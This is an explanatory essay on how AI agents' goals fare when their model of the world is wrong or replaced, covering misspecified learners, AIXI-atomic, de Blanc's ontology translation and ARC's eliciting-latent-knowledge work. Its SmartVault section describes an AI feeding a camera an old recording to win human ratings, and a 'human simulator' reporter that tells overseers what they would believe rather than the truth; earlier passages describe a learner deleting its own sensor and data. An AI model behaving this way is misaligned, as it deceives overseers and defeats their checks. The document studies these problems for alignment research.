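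The learner may also delete the 0.2 hypothesis to save memory. Suppose someone then swaps the coin for one that lands heads a fifth of the time. A learner that had kept the sensor and both hypotheses would typically return to even odds between them after about 34 tosses. A learner left with only the 0.6 hypothesis would keep betting on heads forever. And if it has deleted its record of past tosses, an engineer who adds the original coin's correct value, 0.45, has no data to support it.

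According to the learner's beliefs, each of these changes saves something and risks almost nothing, so an evaluator with the same beliefs would accept them all. The Gödel machine with the worn arm had the same reason not to measure the wear. Its designers had written its false certainty into an axiom, whereas the coin learner acquired most of its certainty from genuine evidence.

Economists have studied a human version of this problem. In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) consider people who ignore data that are useless if their model of the world is right, and ask when they will notice that it is wrong. In one example, a patient is sure that she rarely gets over a cold quickly without medicine, so she tracks her recovery only when she takes it. The medicine does nothing, but to learn this she would have to track her untreated colds too.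 If she had been unsure how fast she recovers without medicine, she would have tracked those colds and found out.

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues also find that a learner tends to discover when its categories are too fine but not when they are too coarse. A robot that distinguishes shiny spoons from dull ones will record the sparks for each and find no difference. If its only category is Metal, it has no reason to record an object's shape, so it never collects the data that would show that shape matters. In their main model, the person can always go back to the data she ignored. A self-modifying system that has deleted its data or removed a sensor is worse off.

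### An agent that believes only in atoms

A false ontology can persist even if the agent keeps every sensor and predicts everything correctly. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* shows this with a thought experiment about an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. AIXI cannot take this as its goal, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict its input. Even if one of these programs contains a detailed model of the world, there is no general way to find the diamonds in it.

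The designers in the thought experiment know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build a variant of AIXI called AIXI-atomic. Each of its hypotheses is a simulated universe of indivisible atoms that follow classical physics. Every simulated atom has a type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function can count the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms in any future the agent considers.

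The agent also needs a bridging rule. Each simulated universe contains one enormously powerful computer that runs the agent, and a fixed function translates simulated light falling on its webcam into predicted webcam data. In the thought experiment, the classical laws, with some awkward additions, also reproduce everything the designers had observed. AIXI-atomic then works like AIXI, but maximises expected diamond instead of expected reward.

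When AIXI-atomic runs in the real universe, it encounters experiments that reveal nuclei and quantum effects. A person in its place would probably decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would go on making diamonds. AIXI-atomic can't reach that conclusion, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. But indivisible atoms can form a computer, and a computer can simulate quantum physics. The simplest hypothesis that still fits the evidence is a universe of classical atoms containing a gigantic computer that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows.

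AIXI-atomic now tries to maximise diamond in the universe that it believes surrounds the computer. It believes a diamond in a jeweller's window is part of a calculation and contains no atoms of type 6. Arbital doesn't predict what the agent would do. That would depend on how the agent thought its actions could affect the outer universe, but there is no reason to expect it to make real diamonds.

One way to describe the agent is that it has a false belief. Another is that it cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon. Arbital points out that the two descriptions imply the same behaviour. Let *A* be the set of classical atomic universes and *Q* the set of universes with quarks. The expected utility of an action *a* is

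$$EU(a)=\sum_{w\in A}P(w)\,U(a,w)+\sum_{w\in Q}P(w)\,U(a,w).$$

If every universe in *Q* has probability zero, the second sum is zero. If those universes have positive probability but their utility is always some constant *c*, the second sum is *c* times the probability of *Q*. This is the same for every action, because no action now can change which physics the universe has. In both cases, only the first sum affects the choice of action.

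For example, suppose an agent of the second kind is 99.9 per cent sure that it lives in a universe with quarks. Action 1 would make a million real diamonds in that universe, but only 10 if the universe is classical. Action 2 would make no real diamonds in the quark universe, but 20 if the universe is classical. The million diamonds don't affect the agent's choice because the utility in *Q* is constant, so action 2 has the higher expected utility, by 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. AIXI-atomic, which gives *Q* no probability, also chooses action 2. Only the first agent is well informed about physics, but an observer who saw only their actions could not tell the two apart.

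In a 2011 online discussion of a post by Stuart Armstrong about ontological crises, a commenter pointed out that an agent never has such a crisis if its designers specify its prior and its utility function in the same ontology, because it can never abandon that ontology. It will either become more and more confused or, if its hypotheses are expressive enough, explain its observations in the old terms. In both cases the utility function still applies unchanged, unlike in de Blanc's paper, where the agent moves to a new ontology. The commenter added that a utility function written by people might then no longer correspond to reality in the way they intended.

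This seems right, and it weakens the argument for fixing an ontology to keep a goal defined. AIXI-atomic's goal stays well defined throughout, but all the strangeness is in its beliefs, where the designers weren't looking for it. The coin learner corresponds to the commenter's less expressive case, although it becomes confident rather than confused.

A commenter on the Arbital page objects that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example, which seems easy and so tempts people to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. The commenter thinks everyone agrees that this approach won't work for real systems. The objection is a fair reply to someone who thinks every AI system must face the problem in this form, but it doesn't help the designer of a fixed formal ontology, who proposes to take the approach the commenter dismisses.

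### Richer hypothesis classes

Allowing more hypotheses can correct the coin learner's error. If it also allows 0.45, the odds for 0.45 over 0.6 will typically be close to 100 to 1 after 100 tosses, and it will refuse the bet. But even if it allows every probability from 0 to 1, its ontology has no term for a coin whose tosses depend on earlier ones. Suppose the coin repeats its last result about four times in five, while still landing heads 45 per cent of the time overall. The learner will settle on 0.45 and never discover that betting on a repeat would gain about £0.60 a toss. A learner with a wider class of hypotheses also needs more data, and if the class can grow without limit, it loses the guarantee that capacity bounds provide.

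AIXI-atomic raises a different difficulty, because its hypothesis class can already reproduce any observation. Arbital suggests a "transparent prior", a class that can still fit any computable sequence of observations but contains only hypotheses with a readable structure. Its deliberately unrealistic example is dynamic Bayesian networks, which represent the world as variables that affect one another over time. With such a network, designers could at least look for the cause of a picture of a diamond. However, the best-fitting network might encode the same giant computer as before, by simulating some other program that in turn simulates the world.

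### Changing how the learner updates

Designers can instead keep the hypotheses and change the rule for updating. Grünwald and van Ommen raise the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data to a power η, the learning rate:

$$\text{new probability}\ \propto\ \text{prior}\times(\text{probability of the data})^{\eta}.$$

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner never updates its beliefs. The SafeBayes method chooses η by how well the learner predicts each new point from the earlier ones. In the curve-fitting example it chose about 0.4, and the predictions became very good. It chooses a value far below 1 only if belief fails to concentrate, so a low η is a warning that the model is wrong. The coin learner gives no such warning because its belief concentrates quickly. If its designers set η to 0.4 anyway, the typical odds after 100 tosses would still favour 0.6, by about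 90 to 1 instead of 82,000 to 1.

*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) proves that some other updating rules reach the truth where Bayes' rule cannot. One kind moves the learner only part of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian one. If the steps are small, the coin learner's belief in 0.6 will hover around 62.5 per cent. Its forecast for heads is then 0.625 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.45, and further tosses no longer change the belief on average. The learner refuses the bet, although it still has no concept of a 0.45 coin. This works because the truth is a weighted average of the two hypotheses. It would not work for a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, because no weighted average of 0.2 and 0.6 equals 0.7.

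### Checking predictions against data

The odds compare hypotheses only with each other, so they can favor a hypothesis that fits the data badly. A simple prediction check catches this error by comparing the winning hypothesis with the data. If the coin's probability of heads really were 0.6, a run of 100 tosses would contain 45 heads or fewer only about once in 600 runs. After 1,000 tosses, the learner would expect about 600 heads, give or take 15, and would see about 450. The check doesn't reveal what the right hypothesis is. A robot that ran 10,000 checks with a threshold of one in 1,000 would also raise about ten false alarms even if its ontology were perfect.

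A check detects only errors in the quantity it scores. Counting heads, for example, would not reveal that the coin repeats itself. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, the learner's mixture scored better than the best single hypothesis on a logarithmic scale, which rewards giving a high probability to what happens. But its predictions were poor by squared error, the measure that mattered for the task. No check on predictions can reveal AIXI-atomic's error, because the giant computer in its model predicts the webcam data correctly.

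Because the learner is almost certain of 0.6, it would also consider running the check a waste of time, as it did the sensor. The designers therefore have to keep the check, the sensor and the stored data out of its control.

### A hypothesis that none of the models fits

Some designers might prefer to give the learner an extra hypothesis that none of the listed models is right. Bayesian updating requires this hypothesis to assign a probability to every possible observation. Suppose the designers give it a prior of 1 per cent and spread its probability evenly over all sequences of tosses. After 100 typical tosses, the extra hypothesis is slightly more likely than the 0.6 hypothesis, and after 200 the odds are about 70 to 1 in its favour.

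But spreading probability evenly over all sequences is the same as assuming a fair coin, so "none of these" is just another model. The learner favors it here because 0.45 is closer to 0.5 than to 0.6. If the coin's true probability were 0.57, the learner would become certain of 0.6 and reject "none of these", even though its models were wrong. The learner would also still prefer the giant computer hypothesis to "none of these", because it fits the data far better than any vague alternative.

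Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues assume that a person gives up a model only after noticing something far more likely under a compelling alternative. Improbable data alone are not enough, because any particular sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has a probability of one in 2<sup>1,000</sup>. They note that in their framework even the slightest belief in the *true* alternative would eventually expose the error. A catch-all hypothesis is weaker than such a belief because it doesn't contain the truth.

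It also gives no guidance on what to do next. A learner that believes "none of these" cannot predict what its actions will lead to, so it cannot compare their expected utilities. The designers have to specify a default, such as stopping and calling an engineer.

### Sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, changes what counts as a hypothesis. Instead of one probability distribution, each hypothesis allows a whole set of them, without any probabilities for which member of the set is right. Economists call uncertainty of this sort Knightian. The agent values an action by its worst case over the set Ψ:

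$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f],$$

where *f* is the reward and μ a distribution in the set. It then chooses the action whose worst case is best. Suppose the coin learner's two hypotheses are "between 0.1 and 0.3" and "between 0.4 and 0.6". Under the second, an even bet on heads could lose up to £0.20 a toss on average, and so could a bet on tails. The best guarantee is zero, so a learner that adopts this hypothesis doesn't bet. It avoids the £0.10 loss on heads and also gives up the £0.10 it could have gained on tails.

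In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) analyse agents that have many such hypotheses and learn which ones hold. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict objects fairly well but can describe people's behaviour only as a set of possible distributions. The distribution may be a different member of the set at every step, and may even depend on the agent's earlier actions. A range from 0.15 to 0.8 would therefore cover the coin that repeats itself, even though the learner has no concept of a repeat.

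They define regret as the gap between the agent's reward and the best worst-case reward under a true hypothesis, and prove that for suitable classes the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that this is an easier target than matching the best hypothesis in hindsight. In the AXRP podcast episode *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that the guarantee only requires the true environment to lie inside the set, whereas averaging over the set would bring back the Bayesian requirement that the truth match something in the prior.

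The method makes misspecification less likely but does not detect it. If the second hypothesis were "between 0.55 and 0.65", the truth would lie outside both sets. A learner that adopted that hypothesis would calculate a worst-case gain of £0.10 a toss from betting on heads, but would lose £0.10 a toss. The designers could protect the learner with a set that covers every possible probability, but then it would never bet on any coin.

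Practical work on the method is also at an early stage. Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm for one important class of problems is not computationally efficient. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent, which handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, the agent had lower worst-case regret than conventional learning agents. When it updates on an observation, it keeps track of the value at stake in the possibilities that the observation ruled out, so that it won't abandon a plan merely because the worst case now looks different.

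None of this would help AIXI-atomic. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, the agent calculates its reward from its own action and observation with a known function, which avoids the ontology problem just as AIXI's reward signal does. Diamond is not an observation, so an agent whose goal is to make diamond would need sets of distributions over worlds described in the terms its utility function is defined on. For AIXI-atomic, those are classical atomic worlds, and none of them contains nuclei, however large the set.

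## What becomes of a goal when its ontology is replaced?

AIXI-atomic explains quantum experiments by imagining a giant computer because its designers gave it no other ontology. A more flexible agent would adopt the better theory and have accurate beliefs about the world, but its goal would still be defined in terms of the theory it had given up.

De Blanc introduces the problem with an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, so the designers can write the utility function in terms of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear as objects. The utility function still needs the movements of atoms as input, but the new model doesn't supply them. This is an *ontological crisis*, and the agent cannot plan until it resolves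 the crisis.

People have coped with similar changes. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Arbital recommends that its members transfer the value rather than decide that warmth doesn't exist and stop caring about it: if X turns out to consist of Y, they should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. *Ontology identification* describes the corresponding step for a machine, *utility rebinding*, as redefining the terms of a utility function so that it applies in a new ontology. It calls a general formula for this an open problem, though De Blanc's paper offers a formula for one small class of ontologies.

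### Matching two models by their predictions

In de Blanc's scheme, programmers write an ontology by hand, define a utility function on it, and leave the translation to an algorithm. They might do this for a family of possible ontologies before switching on the agent. For simplicity, he considers one old ontology and one new one.

Both are *finite state models*, with a finite number of hidden states that the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent performs an action *x*, the world moves to another state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. A table *T*<sup>x</sup> for each action gives the probability of every next state, and a table *A* gives the probability of every sensor reading. Each table has one column for each present state. The two models may have different states, but the method requires the agent's possible actions and sensor readings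 to stay fixed.

The translation depends on a map φ from new states to old ones. For each new state, φ gives a probability distribution over the old states. If *U*(*i*) is the utility of old state *i*, the utility of new state *j* is the average

$$U'(j)=\sum_i \varphi_{ij}\,U(i).$$

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a return map from old states to new ones. He writes it φ<sup>−1</sup>, although it need not be an exact inverse. With good maps, each model can do the other's work. One can start from a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate the answer back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should agree about sensor readings. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the maps should minimise

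$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\varphi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\varphi^{-1}),$$

where *D* adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the columns. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each sensor term, which makes the sizes of the matrices incompatible. This version follows the paper's text.)

The criterion compares states only by how they behave, not by their names. If the new model were the old one with different labels, mapping each state to its relabeled counterpart would get a perfect score of zero.

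### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc tested the criterion on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function is (0, 0, 0, 1). Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

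No map can make the two models agree exactly, because crossing the corridor takes three moves in one and four in the other. De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept adjusting them as long as the score improved. It reached several different stopping points. The best of ten runs gave these maps, with probabilities in brackets where a map divides a cell:

| Cell | Where φ sends this new cell | Where the return map sends this old cell |
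|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old cell 1 | New cell 1 |
| 2 | Old cell 2 | New cells 2 (0.715), 3 (0.270) and 1 (0.014) |
| 3 | Old cells 2 (0.503) and 3 (0.496) | New cells 4 (0.715), 3 (0.283) and 1 (0.001) |
| 4 | Old cell 3 | New cell 5 |
| 5 | Old cell 4 | (no such cell) |

φ maps the new end cells to the old end cells because the sensors identify them. The new middle cell has no counterpart, so φ divides it almost equally between the two old inner cells.

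To translate the goal, one writes φ as a matrix, with a row for each old cell and a column for each new one, and multiplies the old utilities by it:

$$(0,0,0,1)\,\varphi=(0,0,0,0,1).$$

The agent should therefore stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as common sense suggests. If its goal had been to stand one cell to the left of the right end, the result would have been

$$(0,0,1,0)\,\varphi=(0,0,0.496,1,0).$$

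Now new cell 4 is worth 1 and the middle cell about half as much, so the agent would go to cell 4.

De Blanc observes that translating a position into the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle. An agent in the middle cell of the new model that translated its position into the old model and back would assign a probability of only 0.276 to the middle cell, 0.360 to cell 2 and 0.355 to cell 4. The goal of standing at the right end survives this loss because it does not depend on the middle of the corridor.

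### What the map leaves out

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally feasible for large ontologies. The map for the corridor has 20 entries. But an ontology with thirty yes-or-no properties has about a billion possible states, so a map between two ontologies of that size would have about a billion billion entries.

In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought that changing ontologies raised so many hard philosophical questions that searching for a specific algorithm was doomed or at least premature. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes when one swaps the two distributions. The corridor example suggests a partial answer. If the return map sent old cell 3 only to new cell 4, the old model would imply that a step right from new cell 2 could never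 lead to the middle cell, and the divergence would be infinite. To keep the divergence finite, the return map must therefore include the new cell, which a symmetric measure might have left out.

The method also assumes that the new ontology resembles the old one. Each column of φ distributes a new state among old states, so φ cannot represent a state as unlike any of them. Suppose the kitchen robot adopts an ontology that includes the toxic fumes from plastic lids. If its sensors don't detect fumes, the old state that behaves most like "hot meal with fumes" is "hot meal without a spark", which has a utility of 1. The translated goal would then reward the robot for making poisonous meals. Since each new utility is an average of old ones, it must also lie between the old extremes of −10 and 1, so the robot could never rate a newly discovered state as worse than a spark.

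Similar behaviour may not even identify a unique map. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and the robot can turn it over but never look. Exchanging heads and tails leaves every prediction unchanged, so a map that exchanges them scores as well as one that doesn't. The search for a map starts at a random point, and that point could then determine whether a goal of heads becomes a goal of tails.

A critique posted online in 2013 considers a new ontology that is finer-grained than the old one. An agent on a line with positions 0 to 9 prefers higher numbers, then discovers that the line really has positions 0 to 99. A map that drops the last digit gives positions 90 to 99 the same utility, so the agent has no reason to go on from 90 to 99. A commenter replied that de Blanc's map is probabilistic and can blend neighbouring states. It does so in the corridor, where old utilities that rise evenly from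 0 to 1 become new ones of about 0, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 1. The new utilities still rise with every step, but a step into or out of the middle cell is worth only half as much as a step at either end.

The critique would choose among all utility functions that agree with the old one on average, using a prior that favours smooth, symmetrical or simple ones. The designers would have to supply *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about how a goal should extend to new cases. *Reward splintering for AI design* also relies on meta-preferences, including consistency, simplicity and analogy with other values. The critique adds that a discovery often includes a way to translate old concepts into new ones. Special relativity, for instance, explained how to combine speeds as well as setting a limit on them. An agent that learned the theory wouldn't need to reconstruct that part of the translation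 from behaviour.

Even a perfect map between the models wouldn't show why the designers chose the goal. In the old corridor, cell 3 is one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. Some designers might want the agent there to stand next to a door at the right end. Others might want it there because its two-cell charging cable starts at the left end. Both groups would write the utility function (0, 0, 1, 0). In the new corridor, the first group wants cell 4 and the second wants cell 3. De Blanc's method chooses cell 4, where the cable doesn't reach. No algorithm that receives only the utility function and the two models can satisfy both groups, because its input is the same in both cases.

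Later work has mostly changed the question instead of improving the map. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes that designers specify the objects a goal is about, so the agent can find them in whatever model it learns. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, treat the problem as extending a concept safely beyond the cases that defined it, and expect a system to need continual retraining. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions that guarantee a translation between two agents' concepts exists. None of these gives a general rule for choosing between translations that all fit the old cases.

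### When a translation is a choice of values

Once the diamond maximiser has learned about nuclei, it seems obvious that it should count any atom with six protons as carbon. Carbon-12 has six neutrons and carbon-14 has eight, but both form the same chemical bonds, so carbon-14 can also make diamonds. *Ontology identification* asks whether such diamonds should count. The old goal doesn't determine the answer, because it comes from an ontology without neutrons.

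The decision would matter even for ordinary diamonds, because about 1.1 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-13. If only carbon-12 counted, an atom in a diamond would contribute to the goal only if it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12. The chance of this is 0.989<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.95, so an ordinary diamond would lose about 5 per cent of its value. If the agent instead counted every isotope and measured diamond in grams, a carbon-14 diamond would count for a sixth more than a carbon-12 diamond with the same number of atoms, but half of its carbon-14 would turn into nitrogen within about 5,700 years. In the old ontology, all carbon atoms were alike and lasted forever, so the designers had no reason to choose between atoms and grams or to say how long a diamond must last.

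Suppose an agent's goal is to protect persons, and in its ontology a person is a single, indivisible kind of thing. The agent then learns that minds consist of parts and abilities. A chimpanzee has a smaller frontal cortex than a human and no recursive language, but it can plan and has some empathy. Any definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities will either include chimpanzees or exclude them. The agent may know every relevant fact about chimpanzees' brains and still not know which definition to use, because the choice depends on how much to care about them.

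*Ontology identification* suggests separating the formal problem from the treatment of such edge cases. One could first ask how to rebind "carbon" in a world with a single isotope, and then ask how an agent should recognise a case that the old goal leaves open. This division seems sensible, though most of the moral difficulty is in the second question.

Physics has a case in which even the central examples of a term allow two translations. In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field argued that Newtonians who spoke of "mass" did not definitely refer either to what physicists now call rest mass or to relativistic mass. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that their word partially referred to both. *Rest mass* doesn't depend on how fast a body moves. *Relativistic mass* is momentum divided by velocity, and it grows with speed:

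$$m_{\text{rel}}=\frac{m_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}.$$

A body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6 of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1 kg/√(1 − 0.6²) = 1.25 kg. Newtonians believed both that mass stays the same at every speed and that momentum is mass times velocity. Rest mass satisfies only the first principle, relativistic mass satisfies only the second, and no other quantity satisfies both.

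Suppose a Newtonian agent has the goal of maximising mass. It has a 1 kg body, and it can either accelerate the body to 0.6 of the speed of light or leave it at rest and attach another 0.1 kg.

| Option | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate the body | 1 kg | 1.25 kg |
| Attach 0.1 kg | 1.1 kg | 1.1 kg |

The agent should attach the extra material if the goal means rest mass, and accelerate the body if it means relativistic mass. Designers who wanted raw material would presumably prefer rest mass, while those who wanted a projectile with as much momentum as possible might prefer relativistic mass. Relativistic mass also depends on how fast the object is moving relative to the observer. An agent that measured from its own point of view could raise the relativistic mass of the things around it by a quarter just by travelling past them at 0.6 times the speed of light.

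When a goal can be extended in several ways, *Reward splintering for AI design* recommends a conservative mix of the extensions. Here the result depends on what "conservative" means. If the agent averages the two readings, accelerating the body scores 1.125 kg and attaching material scores 1.1 kg, so it should accelerate the body. If it judges each option by its worse reading, accelerating scores 1 kg and attaching scores 1.1 kg, so it should attach material. Choosing a rule for mixing the readings therefore requires another value judgment.

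### How common are such cases?

A commenter on *Which values are stable under ontology* argues that changing an ontology does not harm values. When people learned that they consist of atoms, they redefined "people" and did not stop caring about one another. In the commenter's view, an old value either corresponds to something in the new ontology or was really about something else that does exist. This is reassuring about discoveries with one obvious translation. But an agent still has to find out what its goal was really about, and for mass there are two good candidates.

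Philosophers of science have debated how often this happens. Thomas Kuhn thought that Newton's and Einstein's "mass" referred to different things. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, replies that a term can keep its referent through a change of theory if nothing else nearby fits better. He compares this to weighing a bag of coins to count them. If each coin weighs about 5 grams and together they weigh 51, there must be ten, because there can't be 10.2 coins. By this comparison, the diamond maximiser can safely move from indivisible carbon atoms to nuclei with six protons. But the two kinds of mass are more like a bag that weighs 52.5 grams, which is as close to eleven coins as to ten.

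*Theory-Dependent Terms* (Papineau, 1996) likewise concludes that scientific definitions are imprecise but that this is normally harmless. That may be true for scientists but too optimistic for an agent with a goal. Scientists mostly use "mass" for bodies that move slowly. An agent that maximises mass, and has adopted the relativistic definition, will look for bodies it can accelerate. Optimisation can therefore make a rare disagreement between two definitions common.

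New technology can make definitions that used to agree give different answers, even when fundamental theory hasn't changed. Franklin and colleagues point out that people once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to check and almost always accompanied the other signs of death. A police AI with that definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. Doctors and lawmakers moved to brain death, and if medicine learns to rebuild brains, they will have to revise the definition again.

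### Why nobody may notice

Doctors and lawmakers knew they were redefining death, but an AI system could make a similar decision without anyone noticing, including the system itself.

Ordinary learning doesn't alert an agent when one of its concepts changes. AIXI would move from classical to quantum physics through the same updating that follows every observation, and its reward-based goal would be unaffected. But an agent with a goal about atoms could go through the same learning without any sign that its goal had become ambiguous.

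An AI system's ontology can also change without new physics. *Ontology identification* predicts that a system will find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it revises its theory of what diamonds are. Any retraining of a neural network could have this effect. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that builds its own ontology while exploring the unfamiliar games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The agent infers the types of object, their relations and what the goal might be, and records the hypotheses it has not yet settled. A game's reward can show the agent that it has guessed the goal wrongly, but a household robot that has misunderstood "person" may get no such correction.

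Tests from before the change are unlikely to reveal the problem, because the competing definitions agree on the old cases. At the speed of an airliner, rest mass and relativistic mass differ by less than one part in a trillion. An evaluator that compared two successors on everyday tasks would find no difference, even if one would later start accelerating everything it could to increase relativistic mass.

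Habit can also resolve an ambiguity in a goal. *On the concept of mass in relativity* (Brown, 2007) reports that physicists have largely stopped using relativistic mass and now call rest mass simply "mass". It attributes this to arguments about which definition is more logical and less confusing for beginners, and to standard practice in particle physics. A system that learned the word from recent textbooks would probably choose rest mass, and so interpret its goal according to what is convenient for teaching physics.

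Once the agent has adopted a reading of its goal, it has no reason to reconsider. Arbital notes that an agent that has stopped valuing warmth is just as consistent as one that values the motion of particles, so consistency alone can't show which of them made the right choice. Each will judge later self-changes by the goal it now has. If the mass maximiser has settled on relativistic mass, it will expect to achieve less by returning to rest mass.

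A long series of successors makes this worse, because each step can look natural. Suppose the kitchen robot learns what to keep out of the microwave in a kitchen where everything shiny conducts electricity, and it can detect shine but not conductivity. Its first successor moves to a kitchen with glazed bowls, which are shiny but don't conduct, and keeps them out too. The next successor can measure conductivity. If it looks only at its immediate predecessor, the goal seems to be to keep shiny things out, because that version kept out the bowls. If it goes back to the original examples, it finds that "shiny" and "conducts electricity" fit them equally well. To detect the ambiguity, the system has to keep those examples and compare each new reading of its goal with them, not just with the previous version.

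## Can a goal be specified so that it survives a change of ontology?

A system that keeps its original examples can notice that its goal has become ambiguous, but it can't determine from them which reading its designers would want. The designers might do better to specify the goal in advance in a form that will still pick out the right things in an ontology nobody has seen yet. They could define the goal in terms of sensor readings, restrict the models the system builds, train a translator, use concepts that different ontologies share, or have the system ask people.

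### Sensor readings

Like AIXI's reward, a goal defined over webcam frames stays defined whatever theory of physics the system adopts. But if designers who want diamonds reward the system for each frame that shows one, a photograph of a diamond held in front of the lens earns as much reward as a real diamond and is much easier to produce. The system therefore has less reason to make diamonds as it gets better at finding easier ways to earn its reward.

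The best-known study of this problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, in which an AI system operates doors, locks and traps to protect a diamond. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera will show after each, and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video.

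Suppose one plan stops a robber 90 per cent of the time, and another lets the robber in but feeds the camera an old recording, which works 97 per cent of the time. The system will choose the recording. Adding cameras would help at first. If the system has to fool each camera separately, its chance of fooling four is 0.97<sup>4</sup>, or about 89 per cent, so stopping the robber becomes the better plan. But if a successor could fool each camera 99.9 per cent of the time, the designers would need 106 cameras, unless the successor had also become better at stopping robbers. Christiano and colleagues think it is dangerous to rely on adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

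Having people judge the readings doesn't solve the problem either. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it had grasped the ball and rated it highly.

A self-improving system may also replace its sensors. If it swaps the webcam for a device that measures how objects conduct heat, a goal about webcam frames has to be translated after all. The designers could forbid the swap, but the system would then have to keep an old webcam running and pointed at something that looks like a diamond.

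### Models in which people can find diamonds

To make the goal about diamonds and not pictures of them, designers need some way to find diamonds in the system's model of the world. A transparent prior, which allows only models with a readable structure, would let the system adopt new physics while keeping its models in a form that a search program can examine. The designers could then repeat the same search after every change of ontology.

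One kind of search looks for whatever matches a description. Carbon, for example, is a thing with six protons that can bond to four similar things at the corners of a tetrahedron. A program could look for that pattern without knowing in advance how the model labels it. The description has to be fairly exact, because the atoms in a silicon crystal have the same arrangement. The number of protons distinguishes carbon from silicon, but only in a model that represents protons. A system that designs jewellery may represent a diamond only by its hardness and the way it bends light.

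A search could instead look for the cause of a picture of a diamond. Nobody would need to describe a diamond in the new ontology, but every picture has many causes, including the light, the lens and the person who took it. The designers can narrow the choice by looking for a cause shared by many pictures from different cameras. If a few of the pictures show glass, the shared cause is something that looks like a diamond. An advanced system might even believe that the shared cause is another powerful AI simulating its surroundings.

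Both searches fail if the system uses the readable structure to represent a giant computer that runs some other model, as AIXI-atomic did. The restriction may also make the system's predictions too poor. Engineers use neural networks because training finds good predictors without anyone having to choose the form of the model, and a system that had to give up most of this freedom would probably predict less well.

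### A translator learned from examples

Christiano and colleagues therefore accept whatever model the training produces and ask how to get answers out of it, a problem they call *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). If the SmartVault's predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, information about the tampering must be somewhere in the predictor's calculations. ARC proposes training a second component, the *reporter*, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

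In the main test case of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, both the predictor and the people reason with a network of variables. The people's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's network instead has a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. *Ontology identification* is the paper's name for this special case of ELK, in which the task is to find how the predictor's variables correspond to the people's.

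The intended reporter is a *direct translator*, which finds the points that contain the diamond, checks whether they lie inside the vault, and answers accordingly. But training could also produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

| What happens | What a viewer concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | It is there | There | There |
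| A robber takes it in full view | It is gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber takes it and feeds the camera a false picture | It is there | Gone | There |

People can label only cases they understand, such as those in the first two rows. Both reporters answer these perfectly, so they get the same training score. If people make predictable mistakes, the simulator scores higher. For example, if 20 of 10,000 labels contain such mistakes, a translator that always answers correctly has 20 answers marked wrong, while the simulator has none.

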